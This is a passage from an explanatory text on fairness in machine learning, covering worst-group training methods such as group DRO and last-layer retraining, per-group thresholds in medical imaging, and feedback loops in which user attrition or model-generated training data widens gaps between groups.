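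The remedy was to stop the networks from fitting the training data so closely. With a much stronger penalty on large parameters, group DRO reached 86.7 per cent accuracy on the worst group in CelebA and 84.6 per cent on the worst group in Waterbirds, the pictures of birds on misleading backgrounds. Ordinary training with the same penalty reached 37.8 and 21.3 per cent. When a network cannot fit every group, minimising average loss sacrifices accuracy on the small one. On MultiNLI, the collection of sentence pairs, the penalty did not help, but stopping training early did. With early stopping, worst-group accuracy was 77.7 per cent for group DRO and 66.0 per cent for ordinary training.

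Even then, models generalised less well to new data from small groups. In the penalised Waterbirds model, accuracy fell by 15.4 percentage points between training and test pictures for the smallest group and by 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant that the developer tunes. This raises the loss more for small groups, such as one with 56 pictures, so training gives them more weight. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6 to 90.5 per cent, while average accuracy fell from 96.6 to 93.7 per cent. When they set C too high, the small groups improved but the larger groups got worse.

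### Balancing the data or retraining the last layer

A developer can also use simpler methods to give a small group more influence. One is to weight the examples so that every group counts equally, and another is to discard examples until every group is the size of the smallest. Discarding removes most of the data, leaving 224 of 4,795 pictures in Waterbirds and 5,548 of 162,770 in CelebA.

Another approach retrains only the network's last layer, which turns the features the network has detected into an answer. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, took a network trained in the ordinary way on Waterbirds and tested it on the same kinds of bird against plain grey backgrounds. Its worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8 to 93.7 per cent. A network trained without any images of waterbirds on land or landbirds on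 water went from 38.4 to 94 per cent. Both had evidently learned to recognise the birds, but their last layer relied too much on the background. Kirichenko and colleagues replaced that layer with one fitted on a small set containing equal numbers from each group. They took this set from the validation data, which developers set aside for comparing versions of a model.

The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, with average accuracy in brackets. The figures for balanced weights come from Sagawa and colleagues. The others come from Kirichenko and colleagues, who give no average for the balanced subsample.

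| Method | Group labels used to fit the model | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 74.9 (98.1) | 46.9 (95.3) | 65.9 (82.8) |
| Balanced weights | All training examples | 88.0 (95.1) | 83.3 (92.9) | 64.8 (81.2) |
| Balanced subsample | All training examples | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 |
| Group DRO | All training examples | 91.4 (93.5) | 88.9 (92.9) | 77.7 (81.4) |
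| New last layer | Validation examples only | 92.9 (94.2) | 88.3 (91.3) | 74.7 (82.1) |

Group DRO and the new last layer lowered average accuracy by 0.7 to 4.6 points and raised worst-group accuracy by 9 to 42 points.

The ranking in the table is less reliable than it looks, because researchers tune some methods more carefully than others. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, gave every method the same tuning budget on the three collections in the table and on CivilComments, a collection of online comments. Across all four, worst-group accuracy averaged 73.5 per cent for ordinary training, 78.4 for balanced weights, 78.8 for subsampling and 80.5 for group DRO. Group DRO leads only because of its result on MultiNLI. On the other three collections, subsampling averaged 82.2 per cent and group DRO 81.3, and subsampling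 trained seven times as fast.

Ordinary training also did far better than usual in this comparison, reaching 85.5 per cent accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds. Idrissi and colleagues had chosen its settings and stopping point by worst-group accuracy on validation data. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy across the four datasets fell by 15.6 points for ordinary training and 14.9 for group DRO. A developer with only a few group labels should probably use them to choose between models.

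Fixed weights can fail because a group's size does not show how hard the group is to fit. Suppose the needs of the company's minority also vary, which adds an unavoidable 1 to that group's loss. Equal weights still give a setting of 0, with a loss of 1 for the majority and 2 for the minority. Group DRO gives a setting of 0.25, where both losses are 1.56. Fixed weights of 0.375 for the majority and 0.625 for the minority would give the same setting, but finding them requires solving the worst-group problem first. For non-convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues constructed an example in which no fixed weights work.

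### When nobody has labelled the groups

Most training data does not record who belongs to which group, so group-inference methods guess, usually from how an ordinary model behaves. Just Train Twice (JTT), which Idrissi and colleagues included in their comparison, first trains an ordinary model briefly, so that it learns the easy cue and little else. It then repeats each training example this model gets wrong several times in the data (up to 100 times in the settings Idrissi and colleagues tried) and trains a new model on the result. If the cue is the background of a bird photo, the mistakes should mostly be birds shown against a background unusual for their kind.

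Kirichenko and colleagues quote accuracies for JTT of 86.7 per cent on the worst group in Waterbirds and 81.1 per cent in CelebA, with overall averages of 93.3 and 88.0 per cent. Idrissi and colleagues found hardly any benefit from JTT when they tuned all methods equally. Its worst-group accuracy averaged 74.1 per cent across their four datasets, less than one point above ordinary training. Weighting the classes equally, so that blond counts as much as not blond, gave 76.2 per cent and also needs no group labels.

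The guesses do not have to be very accurate. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) describes a detector that flagged about twice as many Waterbirds pictures as there are true exceptions. In a single run on this one collection, retraining with the flagged groups still raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3 to 80.8 per cent, while the majority groups lost one or two points. Giving extra weight to an ordinary picture does little harm, so false alarms matter less than missed exceptions.

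*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits the examples into two halves without relying on a separate model's mistakes. It averages the network's internal representations of each class, then measures how much closer each example lies to its own class's average than to the other's. Examples below the median go into one half and the rest into the other, and training looks for a model that works in both. Exceptions are only about 5 per cent of Waterbirds, so most examples in the lower half are not exceptions, but it contains more of them than the upper half does. *ProME* then fits a new last layer to several saved versions of the network and keeps the best. Average worst-group accuracy was 87.0 per cent, compared with 83.9 for the best earlier method with the same access to group labels.

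ProME and JTT both need group labels in their validation data. When Idrissi and colleagues removed those labels, JTT's average fell to 54.4 per cent, below the 57.9 of ordinary training. Gourabathina and colleagues designed a correction to the last layer for cases where group labels are unavailable. It gives more weight to examples whose correct answer the model rated unlikely, finds the few directions in the network's representation along which these examples vary most, and adjusts the model's answers only along those directions. They tuned it by accuracy on the worst class and used no group labels at any stage. It had the highest worst-group accuracy on five of seven datasets, but its gain over ordinary training was 6.1 points on intensive-care records and only 0.9 on the GRACE heart-patient data.

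No method that looks for the worst-off group by giving extra weight to a model's mistakes can be safe in general. A model also makes mistakes on examples with wrong labels and on outcomes that nobody could have predicted, and extra weight on those teaches it noise. Wang and colleagues point out that finding groups without group labels always takes some further information or assumption. In Waterbirds, the assumption is that the easy cue is the wrong one.

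### Many overlapping groups

People belong to many groups at once, and there are soon too many combinations of age, sex, clinic and illness to train on one by one. The goal of multi-group learning is a single predictor that does nearly as well on every group as the best available model for that group. Unlike in the worst-group objective, performance on each group is compared with what a model could achieve for that group, so a group whose outcomes are hard to predict does not dominate the training.

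An example adapted from Ardeshir, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk*, shows why overlap between groups matters. A third of patients are older people at a certain clinic, and two-thirds of them are ill. Another third are younger people at the clinic, all healthy. The rest are older people treated elsewhere, half of whom are ill. If the only available models give everybody the same answer, "ill" is best for older patients (42 per cent errors) and "healthy" is best for the clinic (33 per cent). These answers conflict for older patients at the clinic, who belong to both groups. A predictor that answers "ill" for all older patients and "healthy" for younger ones has 42 per cent errors among older patients and 17 per cent at the clinic, so it does at least as well for each group as the best single answer for that group.

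*Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) establishes how much data multi-group learning needs. The number of examples grows in proportion to the complexity of the collection of groups plus that of the collection of models, and both collections may be infinite. Halving the permitted error takes about four times as many examples, compared with eight times for earlier practical methods. No algorithm can manage with substantially fewer examples, however much computing power it has. The new algorithm repeatedly searches for the pairing of a group and a model that gives the largest improvement over the current predictor. The paper also proves that this joint search can be intractable even when searching the groups alone or the models alone is easy.

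The guarantee is weaker for small groups because it limits a group's excess error multiplied by the group's share of the population. If the limit is 0.01, the error rate for a group that makes up 5 per cent of the population can be 20 percentage points higher than under the best model for that group. Keeping every group of that size within one percentage point of its best model takes about 400 times as much data as keeping the whole population within one point. The factor falls to about 20 if each person belongs to a limited number of groups that a program can list.

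Training needs less data when every group has a model that is always right for it. Ardeshir and colleagues proved that, in this case, halving the error takes only about twice as many examples, even with infinitely many groups. Their direct method looks for one classifier that agrees with some available model on each group. This problem is NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist. They suggest instead training one model per group and settling disagreements by a weighted vote.

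### Changing thresholds instead of the model

Retraining may be the wrong first step. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, studied systems that can give more than one answer by listing every label whose score passes a threshold. The developer sets the threshold so that the list contains the right label 90 per cent of the time. With one threshold for all groups, the lists from one ordinary Waterbirds model contained the right label for 89 per cent of all pictures but only 51 per cent of those in the worst group, waterbirds on land.

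Using a separate threshold for each group raised the worst group's coverage to 85 per cent without changing the model. Across eight combinations of network and image dataset, the choice of training method changed worst-group coverage by up to 36 percentage points under a shared threshold, but by at most 2.4 points under separate ones. Retraining a whole network with group DRO raised its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 52 to 74 per cent, but with separate thresholds its coverage was almost the same as the ordinary network's.

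This is partly true by construction, as Octadion and colleagues acknowledge, because a threshold set on a group's own examples will cover about 90 per cent of that group for any model. Coverage also differs from accuracy, since a list containing both "waterbird" and "landbird" always includes the right answer but gives no information. In the worst group, the average list grew from 1.08 labels to 1.28, so at least 28 per cent of the lists included both birds. Better training tended to shorten the lists, though the evidence was too weak to rank the methods. Octadion and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people used such lists to make decisions. Equal coverage produced the most unequal outcomes of any rule tested, because some groups got longer lists.

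In medicine, the threshold determines whose X-ray a doctor looks at first. In *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (July 2026), Pham, Nguyen and colleagues examined rare findings in two collections of chest X-rays. For each finding, they chose the threshold that missed the fewest cases in the worst-served group, provided that at least one alert in 20 was correct. They applied the same threshold to every patient, using group labels only to choose it. The table shows the percentage of rare findings missed.

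| Method | VinDr, all patients | VinDr, worse-served sex | MIMIC, all patients | MIMIC, worst-served racial group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.5 | 70.5 | 85.9 | 96.0 |
| Group DRO | 54.0 | 61.6 | 88.8 | 98.4 |
| Extra weight for rare findings in small groups | 47.1 | 50.7 | 86.6 | 94.5 |
| The same weighted model with new thresholds | 26.9 | 15.7 | 74.1 | 88.0 |

Group DRO helped somewhat in the Vietnamese VinDr collection and did slightly worse than ordinary training in the much larger American one, MIMIC. Moving the thresholds helped more in both, but it still left three-quarters of the rare findings in MIMIC undetected. It also created work, because the number of rare findings flagged per 100 X-rays in VinDr rose from 4.9 to 38.9. Requiring one alert in ten to be correct cut that to 18.2, with 31.3 per cent of findings missed.

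The VinDr percentages are rough because they rest on 56 rare findings. The worse-served sex even appears to do better than patients as a whole, probably because only 49 per cent of the test images are labelled with the patient's sex. Pham and colleagues do not conclude that group DRO is useless. It protects groups as a whole, but the patients at risk here are the members of a particular group who also have a rare disease.

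### Fair at one hospital, unfair at the next

A correction that works on one hospital's data may not work on another's. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, some in the ordinary way and others with group DRO, rebalancing or methods that remove demographic information. The corrections worked on the Boston data. Ordinary models trained to detect an enlarged heart had miss rates about 20 percentage points apart for patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. The best corrected models closed this gap with little loss of overall performance.

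The researchers then tested the models on X-rays from five other collections. Models that were more accurate in Boston were consistently more accurate elsewhere, but models that were fairer in Boston were not consistently fairer elsewhere. The correlation between the fairness gaps in Boston and elsewhere was 0.98 for the pairing of fluid around the lungs with age. It was −0.50 for collapsed lungs with the combination of sex and race, meaning that models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Five of the 16 pairings of disease and attribute had a negative correlation, and three more had only a weak positive one.

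A gap between groups can open when a model is used in a new setting that raises its error rate more for one group than another. One ordinary model, trained on Californian X-rays to recognise healthy patients, wrongly labelled ill women and ill men as healthy at almost the same rate. On the Boston X-rays, that error rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men. Yang and colleagues found that, across 42 comparisons, models whose internal representations encoded the least information about patients' age, sex and race tended to stay fairer in new settings than models chosen for the smallest gap in the original setting. Choosing a model this way gives partial protection to a developer who cannot test at the new hospital, but it does not replace local testing.

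### The levelling-down objection

If fairness means equal error rates, a developer can achieve it by making the better-off group worse off, which is known as levelling down. Suppose a model misses disease in 10 per cent of ill men and 20 per cent of ill women, and nobody knows how to improve the result for women. A model that misses 20 per cent of both has equal error rates, but it harms men without helping women. Yang and colleagues note that enforcing equal error rates often lowers overall performance and can make a model worse for every group. In their tests, fairer models also tended to have larger differences between groups in how reliable their stated probabilities were.

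Defenders of the worst-group objective reply that it does not require equality. The objective has the same value, 20 per cent, for both models, so it gives no reason to harm the men. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues connect it with the max-min criterion of the philosopher John Rawls. Under that criterion, the worth of an arrangement depends on how the worst-off fare, and inequality is permitted if it does not make them worse off.

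The reply is correct but incomplete, because the objective doesn't reward preserving the men's results either. Group DRO would keep moving weight to the women, and the men's results could worsen until they were as bad as the women's. A developer can prevent this by adding a second rule that chooses, among models with the same largest loss, the one with the lowest loss for the next worst-off group. Keeping some weight on the average loss has a similar effect.

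A harder problem arises when the worst-off group gains only a little. Under this objective, a model counts as better if the minority's loss falls from 3.24 to 3.23, even if the majority's rises from 0.04 to 3, which few people would call fair. On the standard image and text collections, the worst group gained far more than the average lost. But those collections mostly contain spurious features, such as misleading backgrounds, and a network can stop relying on these without doing much worse on any group. When groups need different answers from a single model, improving results for the minority worsens them for the majority, and someone has to decide how much worse is reasonable.

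### Who chooses the groups, and who may record them

A worst-group method protects only the groups on its list. If the company listed only the majority, Group DRO would choose −1, and the minority's loss would rise to 4, from 3.24 under ordinary training. Gourabathina and colleagues proved a more general result. Any population divided into groups contains at least one group for which one of two things is true when it is omitted. Either ordinary training was already optimal for the remaining groups, or some solution that is optimal for them treats the omitted group worse than ordinary training does. The theorem does not imply that every omission does harm, but a developer cannot tell in advance which ones will.

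The people who list the groups may not know which ones to include. Gourabathina and colleagues give the example of the COVID-19 pandemic, when new variants, vaccination and earlier infections kept changing which groups of patients mattered medically. Group labels can also be doubtful. For example, the sex recorded in CelebA is the annotators' judgement from a photograph.

The law treats a group label differently depending on how it is used. Group DRO needs the label in training and then applies one rule to everybody. Separate thresholds need it when each decision is made, and rules such as the American ban on using race or sex in lending apply most directly to that use. Octadion and colleagues showed that a program can often guess the label instead. In 30 of 34 combinations of setting and training method, guessed groups gave worst-group coverage within two points of that with true groups.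 They advise against using such guesses for decisions about individuals, because this assigns sensitive labels, sometimes wrong ones, to people who never disclosed any. Rules on special-category data, which in European law includes race and health, may forbid the guess even if it is accurate.

Privacy protection can work against small groups even when the group labels are lawful. Differential privacy is a guarantee that replacing one person's record would hardly change what a training program produces. The usual method caps how far any one example can move the model and then adds random noise. A worst-group method instead increases the influence of each example in a small group. Giving the blond men in CelebA a quarter of the total weight requires counting each of them 29 times as much as an average example, and the cap may cancel this increase.

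Cairney-Leeming and colleagues partly avoid this problem by drawing more examples from the badly served group instead of giving each one more weight, and by adjusting the cap to match. Their method achieved higher worst-group accuracy than earlier private methods with no loss in average accuracy. An extremely small group can still have too little influence, since privacy limits what it can contribute to each training step. Their privacy guarantee covers a person's data and outcome but not their group membership, which may be what that person most wants to keep private.

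## Feedback through users and training data

Methods that train for the worst-off group treat the training data as fixed. But once people use a model, its outputs can change who supplies the data used to train it or a later model, and what that data contains. This feedback loop can turn a small gap between groups into a large one, but it can also close a gap.

### Five kinds of loop

Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, sorted the loops in 24 earlier papers by what a decision changes.

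| Kind of loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who uses the system | Non-native speakers give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them |
| Individual | The person | News recommendations shift a reader's political opinions |
| Feature | What the system records about the person | Repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score |
| Model | Which outcomes enter the training data | A lender learns about repayment only from people who got a loan |
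| Outcome | The result that the system is trying to predict | A lender expects a default and charges more interest, which makes default more likely |

One system can contain several of these loops. Lending could involve all five, since people whom a bank keeps rejecting may also stop applying.

Pagan and colleagues simulated each kind of feedback loop in a recommender system with 1,000 users in two groups. In the sampling loop, users left if the system did not recommend a certain item to them, and each new user was more likely to come from the group that was larger at the time. The group with less interest in the item shrank from 504 users to 89.

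The feature loop removed a bias. The system began by underestimating one group's interest in the item by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each recommendation produced new data that accurately reflected what the user liked, regardless of the system's earlier estimates, so the underestimate eventually disappeared. These simulations show what can happen under assumptions that the researchers chose, but not how often real systems behave in either way.

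### When badly served users leave

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, analysed the sampling loop mathematically. A group that a model serves badly loses users, so it supplies less data. The next model then gives the group less weight and serves it worse still. The number of users n in group g changes from one round to the next as follows:

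n_g(next round) = n_g(this round) × ν(L_g) + b_g.

Here L_g is the group loss, b_g is the number of newcomers, and ν is the share of users who stay, which falls as the loss rises. After each round, the company retrains its model to minimise the average loss over its current users.

This time, the company that must choose one setting for customers who need −1 and customers who need +1 starts with 1,000 users in each group. The loss is the squared distance between the setting and what the customer needs. In every round, the share of users who stay is e^(−loss), and 632 newcomers join each group. The best setting is 0, which gives both groups a loss of 1, so 36.8 per cent of each group, or 368 people, stay. The newcomers bring each group back to 1,000.

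This balance could last for ever if nothing disturbed it. To find out whether it survives a small disturbance, Hashimoto and colleagues derived a condition for k groups of equal size with equal losses. The balance is unstable if

ρ > k × (1 − ν) / (−ν′),

where ν is the share of users who stay at the balance and ν′ is the slope of that share as the loss rises. The number ρ measures how strongly a change in the groups' sizes affects their losses. In general, it is the largest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the slopes of the group losses and the curvature of the average loss. With a single setting, it is simply the sum of the squared slopes divided by the curvature. The slopes here are 2 and −2 and the curvature is 2, so ρ is (4 + 4) / 2, or 4. The right-hand side is 2 × 0.632 / 0.368, or about 3.4. Since 4 is larger, the balance is unstable.

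If the company happens to have 1,020 users who need −1 and 980 who need +1, the best setting moves to −0.02, and the losses become 0.96 for the larger group and 1.04 for the smaller. Then 38.3 per cent of the larger group stays and 35.3 per cent of the smaller, so the difference in size grows from 40 users to 44, and to 49 a round later. While the imbalance is small, each round multiplies it by 3/e, or about 1.10.

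| Round | Users who need −1 | Users who need +1 | Setting | Loss of those who need −1 | Loss of those who need +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,020 | 980 | −0.02 | 0.96 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 1,057 | 950 | −0.05 | 0.90 | 1.11 |
| 20 | 1,172 | 881 | −0.14 | 0.74 | 1.30 |
| 30 | 1,586 | 769 | −0.35 | 0.43 | 1.81 |
| 40 | 3,089 | 683 | −0.64 | 0.13 | 2.68 |
| 50 | 6,412 | 658 | −0.81 | 0.03 | 3.29 |

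After 50 rounds, two groups that started almost equal in size make up about 91 and 9 per cent of users. The smaller group still has 658 users, but nearly all of them are newcomers, because fewer than 4 per cent of its members now stay for another round. The company's figures would look excellent, because it has more than three times as many users as at the start and their average loss has fallen from 1.00 to 0.34.

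The feedback loop can weaken when users leave more readily. If the share who stay were e^(−2 × loss), only 14 per cent of each group would stay when the groups are equal in size. Newcomers, arriving in equal numbers for each group, would then make up most of the users in every round, and a small imbalance would shrink by about a third each time. The result also depends on the loss function. If the loss is the plain distance, the best setting jumps to −1 as soon as the group at −1 is larger, and Hashimoto and colleagues show that no retention function can make the balance stable. Starting from 1,020 and 980 users, a single round would produce groups of 1,652 and 765.

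The example assumes that newcomers keep arriving in equal numbers however badly the company treats one group. If potential newcomers heard about the bad treatment, the smaller group would shrink faster.

Hashimoto and colleagues also simulated a classifier for two groups of equal size. One dividing line worked well for both, but each group's best line was slightly different and did no better than guessing for the other group. Small random differences were enough to start the feedback loop. In most runs, accuracy for one group dropped rapidly after about 300 rounds, and in the run they illustrate, hardly anyone from that group was left after 500.

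### A remedy without group labels

The company could prevent the split by minimising the largest group loss, but the operator of an online service often does not know which group a user belongs to. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore used a form of distributionally robust optimisation that needs no group labels. They considered every reweighting of the examples within a certain distance of the original data, and looked for the model with the lowest average loss under its worst reweighting.

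The developer has to assume a minimum share of users, α, for the smallest group. The permitted distance, measured by the chi-squared divergence, is then (1/α − 1)². For any group with at least that share, one of the permitted weightings puts all the weight on it. The worst-case loss is therefore at least as high as the loss of every such group, including groups nobody has identified.

In practice, training comes down to minimising the average of

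[max(loss − η, 0)]²,

where η is a cut-off that the developer tunes. An example with a loss below the cut-off counts for nothing, and the squaring gives the largest losses extra weight. With a cut-off of 0.5, a loss of 0.4 counts as 0, a loss of 1 as 0.25 and a loss of 2 as 2.25.

In the example with two groups, a method that held the setting at 0 would keep 36.8 per cent of each group, whatever its size. An initial difference of 40 users between the groups would fall to 15 after one round and 5 after two. In the simulated classifier, the robust method kept accuracy at about 80 per cent, and a group that made up 1 per cent of the users still had 75 per cent accuracy.

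Hashimoto and colleagues then tested the method on people, with an autocomplete system that suggested the next word of a tweet. They trained simple language models on 366,361 tweets, varying the share of tweets in African American English from 10 to 90 per cent. Crowd workers retyped ten tweets in either African American or standard American English using one of the models. The workers rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would use the system for their own writing. The researchers collected 1,000 responses and used them to simulate how the two groups of users would grow or shrink.

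For African American English, the robust method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and the share of users who would continue from 70 to 85 per cent. Both figures fell slightly for standard English. A group with b newcomers per round and a constant retention rate ν eventually settles at b / (1 − ν) users. That is 3.3 times the number of newcomers per round at 70 per cent retention and 6.7 times at 85 per cent, so the increase in retention would eventually double the group's size.

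The experiment measured people's reactions, but the researchers simulated the feedback loop, so no users left. Running the loop live would have cost too much. The researchers also assigned each worker a dialect, and someone retyping another person's tweet may care less about bad suggestions than someone who writes that way every day. The workers' comments suggest that they valued help with slang more than help with common words, which may be why the robust method satisfied them more than its training loss would predict.

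Like other methods that give extra weight to a model's mistakes, this one can cause the model to learn noise. It may also protect unlucky members of a group that does well on average. Hashimoto and colleagues warn that an attacker could imitate a badly served minority by supplying strange data. They consider the method unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans and admissions, where the people it protects may not be those who have suffered discrimination.

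### Fairness rules that miss why users leave

If a company does know its users' groups, it might require the model to treat them equally. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (Zhang, Tekin and colleagues, 2019) shows that this can fail, or even speed up the feedback loop, if the rule equalises something other than what makes users stay.

People leave different services for different reasons. Patients may abandon a diagnostic tool that gives them wrong answers, while loan applicants may abandon a bank that turns them down, whether or not it judged them correctly. Suppose a diagnostic tool must flag the same share of each group as ill. It could satisfy this rule and still be wrong for 10 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of the other. If everyone who gets a wrong answer leaves, and each group gains 100 newcomers a round, the groups will settle at 1,000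 and 333 users even if the error rates never change. Retraining would widen this gap, because the tool would give the larger group more weight.

Zhang and colleagues proved a general version of this for two groups. They assume that whenever a group's share of the users rises, the next model serves that group better and the other group worse. If this condition holds and the system starts with almost no users, a group whose share begins to fall keeps losing share in every later round. The condition can hold when a developer minimises average loss subject to a common fairness rule, such as equal approval rates or equal false positive rates for both groups.

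If errors drive people away, a rule that equalises the groups' losses also equalises retention and breaks the loop, so the result is not an argument against fairness rules in general. But to choose such a rule, a company needs to know why people leave, and those who have left are the hardest to ask. Zhang and colleagues also cite a case in which a rule harms the people it was meant to help. A lender that equalises approval rates among creditworthy applicants may lend to more people in one group who cannot repay, and their credit scores then fall.

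### When a model's output becomes training data

A feedback loop can also form without users leaving. People post text and pictures that a model has generated or labelled, and developers collect them from the web to train the next model. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) studied when this makes a bias grow.

They use the example of photographs of women in healthcare, with twice as many nurses as doctors and nothing in the picture to tell them apart. As with the pictured cooks, always picking the most likely answer exaggerates the majority, while sampling (drawing answers at random in proportion to their probability) does not. Suppose the collection starts with 3,000 pictures and each round adds 1,000 more, of which people label 200 correctly and the model labels 800. If the model picks the most likely answer, it labels all 800 "nurse", and the share of the collection labelled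 "nurse" rises from 67 per cent to 73 per cent after one round and 87 per cent after ten. If it samples, the share stays at about 67 per cent, but the model mislabels more pictures.

Taori and Hashimoto proved a limit on how far the bias can grow. Let δ be the most that a model's output can exceed the bias of its own training data, and suppose that each round adds m examples labelled by people and k labelled by the model. The total increase in bias can never exceed

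δ × (m + k) / m.

If the model's output eventually exceeds the original bias by x, the data exceeds it by only x × k / (m + k), because people's labels add no excess. The model adds δ to whatever bias is in the data, so x = x × k / (m + k) + δ, which gives a limit of x = δ × (m + k) / m. This is five times δ if the model labels 80 per cent of the new examples and twice δ if it labels half. With no new human labels, there is no limit.

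Their experiments mostly followed this pattern. In one, they trained an image classifier on a collection in which half the pictures showed dogs. Over 90 rounds in which the model labelled 80 per cent of the new pictures, the share it called dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points. This classifier picked the most likely answer, but networks that fit their training data exactly sometimes behave as if they were sampling, because their answers on uncertain pictures reproduce the proportions in the data.

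The loop was much stronger with imSitu, the collection of pictures in which an earlier model had exaggerated the share of women among cooks. Taori and Hashimoto looked at activities in which 60 to 80 per cent of the people were women, about 70 per cent overall. Their first model labelled 90 per cent of the people as women. After 16 rounds, this rose to 97 per cent if the model labelled most of the new pictures and 95 per cent if it labelled half. In activities with more men, the model labelled a growing share of people as men.

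An experiment with GPT-2, a small early language model, gave it further training and compared two ways of generating text. Nucleus sampling draws words at random from the more likely ones, while beam search looks for the most likely continuation as a whole. After 13 rounds of feedback, the average number of quotation marks per text, a sign of repetitive writing, had risen from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search. Toxic text did not increase with either method. With beam search, it fell from 14.5 to 11.5 per cent of outputs because the model was less toxic than its training data and the feedback loop amplified that difference too.

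The researchers could stabilise beam search by training the model until it had nearly memorised its data, which reduced the quotation marks to 0.8. But the model's perplexity on new text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, rose from 32 to 599. Sampling gives the same stability with far less harm to the model's predictions. Today's assistants usually sample, but preference training can concentrate their answers much as a low temperature does, so their output may be a riskier source of training data than a pretrained model's.

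### How a small group disappears

Sampling in proportion keeps a group's share stable only on average. Suppose a group makes up 1 per cent of the pictures that an image generator produces, and developers train the next generator on 100 of them. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of the 100 shows the group. If so, the next generator cannot learn to draw it, and the group never reappears without new pictures from other sources. Larger samples make this less likely in any one round, but rare kinds of example are still the first to disappear. Researchers call this gradual loss of variety model collapse.

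In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) studied how training models on the outputs of earlier models affects groups of people. In one series, they trained each image generator on its predecessor's images and each classifier on its predecessor's labels. With CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, accuracy fell by 15 per cent and the minority group disappeared completely. They found that such loops can make models unfair even if the original data was not biased.

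Wyllie and colleagues also tried using the loop deliberately, selecting each batch of training examples to represent intersecting groups. This reduced the differences between groups that the other loops produced. They prefer their method to the robust method from Hashimoto and colleagues, which protects whoever has high losses, not specifically people who have faced discrimination. Unlike the robust method, theirs needs group labels. In the experiments, another model supplied these labels, so its mistakes could also enter the loop.

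### A language model trained on its own biographies

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested the same kind of loop on the half-billion-parameter version of the language model Qwen 2.5. They first trained it on 27,752 biographies written by people, with equal numbers from 28 professions. Then, for five rounds, they trained on biographies that the model generated, either by continuing the opening words of a real biography or by writing a new one when given three real examples. In some series, each round continued training the previous round's model, and in others, training started afresh each time.

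Each model chose between two professions for the subject of a real biography. The measure of bias is the difference between the model's accuracy for men and for women in the same profession. The table shows the typical difference across professions, in percentage points.

| Round | Human text only | Continued openings, same model | New biographies, same model | Continued openings, fresh start | New biographies, fresh start |
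|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 17.5 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 11.3 | 15.4 | 18.8 | 17.4 | 16.4 |
| 3 | 12.4 | 15.9 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 18.2 |
| 4 | 12.6 | 20.4 | 13.9 | 18.3 | 19.7 |
| 5 | – | 19.4 | 13.5 | 17.9 | 18.9 |

Repeated training on human-written biographies did not widen the gap, so the generated text probably caused the widening. Some of the changes followed familiar stereotypes. In the series that used the same model to continue openings, the advantage of female nurses over male ones grew from 9 to 43 points, and the advantage of male attorneys over female ones grew from 21 to 49.

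Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before a model's general ability collapses. The best support comes from the series with fresh starts, where the gap rose by about five points while scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell only from 42 per cent to between 37 and 39. When training continued with the same model, MMLU scores fell much further. However, they also fell to 35 per cent when the model was trained on human text, so the generated text was not the only cause.

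Bias did not grow steadily in every series. In the one with new biographies and the same model, the gap returned almost to its starting point. By then, however, the model scored 25 per cent on MMLU, no better than guessing, and its accuracy on professions had dropped from 80 to 72 per cent, so the narrower gap is hardly an improvement. Single results also varied widely. In one series, the gap for physicians was 29, 15, 5, 44 and 12 points in successive rounds. On CrowS-Pairs, the benchmark of sentence pairs, the gender score was slightly closer to neutral after five rounds of continued openings than at the start, although another benchmark showed twice as much bias.

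Taori and Hashimoto's guarantee that sampling keeps bias stable depends on a supply of fresh human data. It also assumes that the model closely reproduces the bias of its training data, which a small model may not do. Proskurina and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.9, close to the model's own probabilities, but every biography in their later rounds was at least partly generated, so their results need not contradict the guarantee. The effect they found should be weaker when developers mix generated text with plenty of human text.

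### People who learn from the model

People can also carry a bias from one model to the next. If a biased system changes how its users think, their later writing and judgements will be more biased too, and that bias can remain in the training data even if developers remove all generated text.

Pagan and colleagues simulated this feedback with their recommender system. Each recommendation made a user slightly more interested in the item, and each omission made the user less interested. Users who started with above-average interest ended up very interested, while the others lost most of their interest. One group was more interested from the start, so the difference between the groups grew. The simulation is based on the assumption that people become more interested in what a system shows them.

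Glickman and Sharot found some direct evidence for that assumption in experiments where people became more biased after working with a biased AI system. To complete the loop, a later model would also have to learn from those people's changed judgements. The effect may also depend on the task and the length of exposure, since Wang and colleagues found that briefly showing people stereotyped image search results had little effect on their beliefs.

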